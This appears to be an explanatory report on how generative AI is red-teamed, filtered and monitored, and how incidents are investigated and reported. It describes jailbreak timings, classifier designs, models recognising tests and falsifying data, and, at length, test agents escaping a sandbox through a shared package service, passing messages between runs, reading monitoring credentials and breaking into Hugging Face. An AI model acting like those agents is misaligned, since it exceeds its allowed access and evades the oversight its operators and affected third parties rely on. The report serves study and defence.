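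Automated attackers can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours of computing on a single standard AI chip, or almost 23 years. The estimate covers only Astra's side of the exchanges, not the computing that the attackers used.

An automated attacker that finds a successful attack may keep producing variations on it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems that learned by trial and error found only a narrow range of successful attacks. An automated judge may also miss new kinds of harm if it was trained only on familiar ones. But automation is no longer limited to easy targets. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

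Government testers can compare different companies' systems, and AISI had studied more than 30 leading ones by late 2025. AISI reported in its 2025 review that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. But its tests of safeguards concentrate on threats to national security and public safety, so they would be unlikely to reveal that a photo editor can make fake nude images of users' colleagues. Developers can fill some of these gaps with bug bounties.

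### How long safeguards hold against expert attackers

AISI often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak some systems rose sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection and faster work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

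Other parts of the same systems may be much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer cannot repair the copies.

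More capable models are not necessarily safer. AISI tested this with attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it wrote up with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, with how often the attacks worked on that model. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their safeguards. The weak correlation alone doesn't prove this, but AISI had also worked with several of the companies and seen their defences.

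Experts could still bypass model safeguards in 2026. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked in long conversations in which the model used tools. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

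The need for six hours of expert work would stop many casual users, and AISI expects that novices would need far longer than its own staff. A well-funded criminal group could easily spare the time. A universal jailbreak also needs to be found only once, because the finder can then share it with people who have no skill. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

### What an attack success rate measures

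An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated test conditions. If 20 of 1,000 attempts work, the rate is 2%. It is easy to misread because the conditions vary so much. OpenAI reported all these results for the same model, GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | What counted as a success for the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | The model failed to refuse a request | 8.5% |
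| OpenAI's automated prompt injections | An attack worked on a single attempt | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections | At least one of 15 attempts worked | 8.5% |
| Jailbreak testing by four private organisations | A jailbreak met OpenAI's severity criteria | None found |

The two 8.5% figures measure different things. In the cyber test, OpenAI attacked the model without its usual filters, using requests written in advance. With safeguards on, Gray Swan tested whether agents would follow hidden instructions, such as one to steal data. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026 and counted a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, Astra was a clear improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.0%.

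The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the two prompt injection results. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is almost three times that, so its attacks were probably stronger or its scenarios harder to defend.

Results also depend on where the attacks come from. OpenAI created its fixed set by telling automated attackers to jailbreak its earlier models. On the set's high-risk biology requests, the older model Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that such low scores do not represent how the older models handle real traffic, because it designed the attacks to beat them. Half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's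 style.

Zymet and colleagues show how much a red-teaming result depends on the attack used. They ran three versions of an automated attack system, each for 10,000 attempts, with the same AI judge. The success rates were 25%, 36% and 57% against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9%, 16% and 45% against the larger Llama-3-70B. Every version succeeded less often against Llama. But comparing only the weakest attack on Mistral (25%) with the strongest on Llama (45%) would make Llama look easier to break.

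A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing harmless requests along with dangerous ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, therefore tested Astra with both kinds. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, so a biology student's legitimate questions would be blocked nearly five times as often.

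### Two calculations: rare failures and repeated attacks

Suppose testers try 10,000 conversations representative of normal use and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The same calculation for *n* conversations gives the 3/*n* rule.

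A service with 100 million conversations could therefore have as many as

100,000,000 × 0.0003 = 30,000 failures

and still be consistent with the perfect test result. The true number could also be far lower, or zero. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million representative conversations without a failure.

This calculation applies only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Red-teamers choose unusually hostile requests, so if 2% of their attacks succeed, that does not mean 2% of ordinary conversations will go wrong. Hostile testing that finds no failures is encouraging, but it also cannot be converted directly into a failure rate for the public.

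The second calculation concerns attackers who keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time, it fails 99% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 99% after 459 independent attempts. An automated attacker could make that many attempts quickly, so the safeguard may give little protection against a persistent one. Rate limits and account bans can help by reducing the number of attempts, even if they do not make any single attempt less likely to work.

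Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a request that the model reliably refuses may never work, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. OpenAI partly addresses this with automated attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation. It counts the model as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

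### Models that recognise a test

Testers have to assume that a model behaves in much the same way in tests and in use. That assumption becomes doubtful when a model can tell it is being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test so often and the testing period was short.

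OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that Astra's better behaviour was not just a response to being tested, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

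Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks. Dismissing the attacks for that reason would be risky, because other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding their limits.

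Convincing tests are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. Tests can also cause harm. In ten of a later set of 122 cyber test runs, AISI found a total of 19 cases in which agents went beyond the limits of the test. Some of this activity targeted real people and organisations. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert.

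### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. The term means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The researchers found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for what testers should examine or report. All six exercises they examined uncovered problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the company had fixed what the testers found.

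Incentives may also make a company's own testers hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers may recommend it but lack the power to make it happen. In the worst case, a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model and use this as a stamp of approval.

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that in the same paper, attackers in every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that this happens because standard benchmarks measure known harms, while red-teamers can discover new ones and test a product in its actual setting. They aim to use repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks not worth attempting, but they do not claim that red-teaming makes a system safe.

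The two sides therefore agree that red-teaming cannot certify safety. They differ over how much it achieves in practice, which depends on what developers do with the findings. Some evidence since 2024 favours red-teaming's defenders. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests came after companies had put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, an outcome not seen in any of the six earlier exercises.

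Public reporting has improved less. OpenAI describes its severity criteria and some of the computing it used, but doesn't say how many "additional jailbreaks" its searches found. Feffer and colleagues propose questions that would make reports more informative, including which version the testers attacked and with which safeguards, what level of risk was acceptable, who is responsible for each fix, and how they will check that it works. The company behind the homework app could ask its supplier the same questions before relying on a claim that the model has been red-teamed.

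## Finding failures once people are using the system

After release, a developer has five main ways to learn about failures that its tests missed. Automatic filters flag suspicious requests and answers, and staff review the flagged accounts. Users complain, deployers pass on problems from their own products, and outside researchers report flaws.

Each route can catch things the others miss. If a man uses the photo editor to make a fake nude of a colleague, a filter may detect the image. If it doesn't, the developer will probably find out only if the colleague complains, and she may not know which tool he used. Potapov describes a similar problem with text in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*. A blackmailer can use a chatbot to write threats that aren't explicit enough to trigger a filter, then send them to the victim on another service.

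### How a filter works

The classifiers that check requests and answers are often small AI models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are a well-documented example.

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written description of what the filter should allow and block. An AI model uses this to write example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filter on them to score new conversations. Anthropic then chooses the score at which the filter blocks a conversation. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also blocks more harmless ones. In its experiments, Anthropic usually set the cut-off so that the filter would block one in 1,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

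When a score passes the cut-off, the platform can block the answer, warn the user or send the conversation to a human reviewer. It can also respond more strictly if the user keeps trying. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI may warn a ChatGPT user who seeks child sexual abuse material, suspend the account temporarily, or remove it permanently after repeated violations.

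Developers can find abuse images that investigators already know about with a simpler method, hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known images. Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated picture, so an image generator also needs a classifier.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025 and 2026

In the first version of Anthropic's system, one classifier read the request and another read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the system refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

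*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

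Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This made the filter 50% more expensive, so Anthropic added a cheaper filter that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The cheaper filter can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because the exchange classifier checks them.

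In the latest version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first filter is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing. Running it takes almost no extra computation. The probe also smooths its score over a run of text, so a single alarming word is less likely to cause a refusal. Anthropic tried this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. For every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second filter, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal.

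| System | Computing cost compared with the older filter | Serious flaws found by attackers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus second filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight.

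The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The older filter added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, while the newest one adds about 1%. Wrongful refusals fell by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older filter in their own table refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the newest one.

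The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. With only one flaw found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 2.8 per 100,000 at the 95% confidence level, which is worse than the older filter's 1.9. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

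A filter's refusal rate also depends on how much it is designed to block. These filters covered a narrow set of weapons questions. The much broader filters on Fable 5 intervened in up to 5% of sessions.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations:

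100 harmful conversations × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 harmless conversations × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 54 is raised by a harmful conversation. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the company must pay for about 425 hours of review, only eight of them spent on harmful conversations. Reviewers who see dozens of harmless conversations in a row may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. They never see the other five harmful conversations, because those raise no alarm.

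The company could raise the cut-off. Suppose this reduces wrongful flags to 0.05%, but the filter then catches only 80% of harmful conversations. Reviewers would get 80 true alarms and 500 false ones, which is much more manageable, but the filter would miss 20 harmful conversations instead of five.

It could instead add a second filter. If this filter passes on 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 86 true alarms and 250 false ones. A second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

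The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. A wrongly blocked answer may annoy a chemistry student, who can rephrase the question, but a wrong report to the police could send officers to the student's home. Plans for real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 10,000. If they occur in one in ten million, the same filter produces about 50,000 false alarms for each plan it could catch. No company could responsibly send all of those to the police, so people have to decide which ones matter.

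### From a flagged account to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews possible threats of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers then read the exchange in light of the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a closer investigation. Users can appeal. OpenAI says it also tries to find a banned user's other accounts.

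Investigators use set criteria, and sometimes advice from mental health experts, to examine the small number of cases that may involve serious real-world harm. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without stating the target, method and time of an attack.

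*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for this number. To judge whether the threshold for referrals is sensible, outsiders would need to know how many alarms reviewers examined and how often the police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

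Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or picture, and sends more when it learns more about a serious case, so the total is not a count of offenders. Reviewers can often identify such material from the picture itself, but to assess a threat of violence they have to predict what somebody will do.

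### The privacy objection

The argument over these predictions intensified in February 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the account of the Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect eight months before the attack without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The shooting killed eight people in Canada, and Canadian politicians called for clearer duties to report.

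The law professor Michael Geist objects in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a low threshold for reporting to the police could expose innocent people to investigation. The logic behind such reporting could also extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to the police each year.

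Threats are also hard to judge from a conversation alone. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that professionals assess a threat partly from a person's medical and criminal history and access to weapons. A chatbot company usually has only the conversation, which may be part of a crime novel, a game or an angry outburst. If the law punished companies for failing to report, it would encourage them to send the police anything ambiguous. People might also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, even when doing so could help them.

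These harms are already real for some people. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge alone does not show whether she would have hurt anyone. Even when a report does prevent an attack, it is hard to confirm that the report was justified, because the attack never happened.

Supporters of regulation reply that companies already monitor conversations and decide when to call the police. Without common rules, each company sets its own threshold. The Government of British Columbia (2026) therefore asked for national standards with clear reporting thresholds for credible risks. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada to immediately bring consumer chatbots under its planned online harms law.

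In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. An advocate quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) said its effect would depend on the details. Critics in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warn that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report too much. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija could not establish whether he meant this bill or a new one.

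Under one compromise, companies would send reports to an independent body with trained threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence agency. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting but points out that companies would still have to scan private conversations to find the cases. The base-rate arithmetic supports his warning against a broad duty to report, but it isn't a reason to keep the reporting threshold secret. Publishing the numbers of alarms, reviews and referrals would help both sides without exposing anyone's conversations.

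Police may also ask for conversations that no filter has flagged. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that US police need a warrant to obtain chat logs because the logs are as private as email.

### Complaints from users and deployers

Users often notice failures that no filter is designed to detect. If the homework app tells a student that a poisonous experiment is safe, the text may contain no forbidden words and score close to zero, but the student's teacher might spot the mistake at once.

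A useful complaint contains the request, the answer, the time, and what happened afterwards. The developer also needs to know which version of the model was running and what instructions the app had added. A student using a homework app cannot see either, so the company that runs the app should attach them before forwarding the complaint. The company should also group similar complaints, because thirty wrong answers about the same experiment suggest a fault that engineers can reproduce, while a single one may be chance.

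A deployer can remove details that identify the student, but if it removes too much, the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. The scrambled user identifier can help by linking several requests from one person.

Complaint numbers are a poor guide to how common a harm is. A student who gets an unhelpful answer may complain immediately, while someone who believes a false answer has no reason to. People depicted in fake images may never have used the product, so they can complain only if the reporting form works without an account.

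Apps built on AI models also need their own ways to find abuse, because the model developers' filters do not cover everything that happens inside the apps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detection tool and guidance for companies that build on its models. According to EconoTimes, the guidance covers prevention, detection and reporting by users.

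### Bug bounties and the right to report a flaw

Some flaws become known only when an outsider deliberately looks for them. A bug bounty sets out which systems people may attack, what counts as a success and how much a valid report earns. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and the developer reproduces it, decides how serious it is and tries to fix it before the details become public.

Anthropic's bounty for its classifiers rewarded only universal jailbreaks for questions about weapons. This narrow scope made results easy to compare, but it excluded other serious flaws, such as a photo editor that undresses people in pictures. Some bounties also admit only invited participants. A general disclosure programme accepts reports from anyone about any serious flaw, usually without promising payment.

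Researchers who test a system without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued for finding a flaw that the developer would want to know about. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, can prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, avoid unnecessary harm and report what they find.

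*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form, that developers run broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. Much of this comes from software security.

The shared system matters because the same attack often works on models from several companies, which tend to use similar training data and methods. A researcher who reports a jailbreak only to OpenAI may leave users of other models exposed. Deployers need warnings too. If the homework company knew about a flaw, it could switch off the risky feature while the developer worked on a fix.

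Sharing a working jailbreak is risky because criminals can use it too. A coordinator could first send full details to developers who can reproduce and fix the flaw, give deployers a general warning, and publish more later. This works less well for open-weight models, since downloaded copies keep the flaw.

Parts of the proposal have since become more common. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and supported Anthropic's red-teaming, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. A company that adopts it can authorise testing only of its own systems, and some tests are illegal even if a company has promised safe harbour. Potapov advises developers to involve lawyers before any child-safety testing and to design the tests so that nobody deliberately generates abuse images.

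Companies have shared more information about abusers than the 2025 proposal required. A platform that identifies someone exploiting children can alert other platforms through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition. Potapov says Lantern has handled more than two million signals and supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. The Frontier Model Forum lists information sharing and early warning systems among the measures its members use or are studying. A company warned about an abuser can check a particular account, but a company warned about a jailbreak must test its own model and work out whether anyone has already used the flaw.

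## Investigating incidents and reporting them

When an alarm or a complaint reaches the developer, somebody has to decide whether it could be the start of a serious incident. If it looks serious, investigators need to stop the harm, save the evidence, find the cause and warn the people affected. They may also have to tell a regulator. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the alarm worked. One unusually well-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test.

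### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI uses the ExploitGym evaluation to measure how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The models work as agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a shared service inside OpenAI that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how they used this service to get out of the sandbox.

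The incident began during ordinary training runs. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept trying, and tried unsuccessfully to break into Artifactory to get internet access. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they had a working message board. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get online. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission.

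On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

It went on for another week, until the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. On 5 July responders opened a security incident and found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service down, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. The next day they brought a rebuilt version online and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

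Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test questions. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

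Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

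### Where escalation failed

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face: the team's observation in May, the alert on 27 June and the outage in July. People looked into the alert and the outage, and correctly linked the June activity to ExploitGym. But agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so the responders may have seen the activity as part of the test. They needed to ask whether the agents were attacking anything besides their assigned targets.

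In July the responders treated the problem mainly as a flaw in Artifactory. They removed the shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable route, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were exchanging information across separate test runs. The unreleased research model behind most of the attack had also been trained while the first message board and the internet access were available, so repairing Artifactory could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

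These mistakes happened even though OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, already covered how to detect, investigate and report critical safety incidents. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories. A security engineer might recognise a stolen password without seeing why notes between agents matter, while an alignment researcher might do the reverse.

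Even after the decisive alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. One agent solved its original test problem three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

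OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had established a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

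This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but the research can resume afterwards, whereas Hugging Face could not undo the copying of its code. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation already knowing what the monitor had to catch, and the next incident may look different.

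The company is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It needs these rules because the people who first notice a problem may lack the authority to stop an expensive training run.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI acted fast once it connected its tests to the attack, telling Hugging Face and the public within about a day. But the announcement came ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and ten weeks after the first note on the message board. To judge a response fairly, outsiders need to know when the event occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer notified others.

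A long gap between an incident and its detection points to weak monitoring or a missed warning. A gap between detection and notification may mean that investigators are still checking the facts, or that the company is keeping quiet. A strict reporting deadline can shorten the second gap, but it does little about the first if it runs only from when the company discovers the incident, because a company with poor monitoring could still meet every deadline.

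Detection can also happen in stages. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 27 June and an administrator-level break-in on 5 July, but did not discover the link between its agents and Hugging Face until 20 July. Companies will file reports with many errors and gaps if the legal deadline runs from the first suspicion, but they have a reason to delay reaching a firm conclusion if the deadline depends on it. Regulators can reduce this problem by accepting a short first report that the company may correct later.

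### The US guidance in five stages

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes used for AI tests. The guidance uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence".

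The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition covers training, testing and everyday use, and includes actions that affect no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

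By these definitions, the failed attempt to get online on 8 May looks like a near miss. The agents' unauthorised internet access on 26 May was probably a control incident, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders could therefore have recognised that something reportable had happened without foreseeing the later attack.

The definition leaves out many of the harms that generative AI causes. It doesn't cover the homework app telling a student that a poisonous experiment is safe, because no agent has broken its limits. It also excludes a man using the photo editor to undress a colleague in a picture, because he instructed the system to do it. Even an agent that follows a command hidden in a web page falls outside the definition, because an attacker directed it. Companies still need to investigate such cases, so they need other criteria to find them.

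The guidance divides the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation involves limiting what agents can do. Operators should give agents access only to the systems and tools they need, restrict them to approved network addresses, and let them communicate only through intended channels. Where possible, operators should discard the computing environment after one use so that nothing left by one agent can help the next. They should also tell agents the limits of the task and assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. OpenAI's shared Artifactory service, which used the same credentials for many separate runs, gave agents several of the opportunities these practices aim to remove.

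People also have to prepare, and the agencies recommend criteria for scoring severity, practice drills, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A clue like that could save days if the victim knows where to send it and the developer's staff know how to act on it.

During detection, staff monitor for unexpected activity and check and protect the monitoring tools. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that could interfere with such a tool might prevent the next alert.

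In the response stage, responders have to preserve evidence and shut down the activity, and these two jobs can conflict. Wiping an infected machine may stop an attack but also destroy the only record of how it began. On 5 July OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage before rebuilding the service, which allowed investigators to examine it later.

In the recovery stage, operators should verify and strengthen containment before restarting any agents. OpenAI blocked the known route before its restart on 7 July, but agents found another almost immediately. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was more cautious and decided separately for each kind of work whether the models could run again. It kept ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests to resume.

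The agencies then recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These audiences need different information. Hugging Face urgently needed to know which credentials the agents had, while other developers needed to know how the agents had escaped. Slides from a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets set criteria.

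NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a workshop held on 14 May, two days after an OpenAI agent left the first note on Artifactory. It records that more than 400 people took part and discussed misuse, malfunctions and agents' unintended actions. NIST still plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to help clarify which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

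### OpenAI's deadlines for telling the public

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident quickly but did not disclose another until researchers had made it public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits to the site in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

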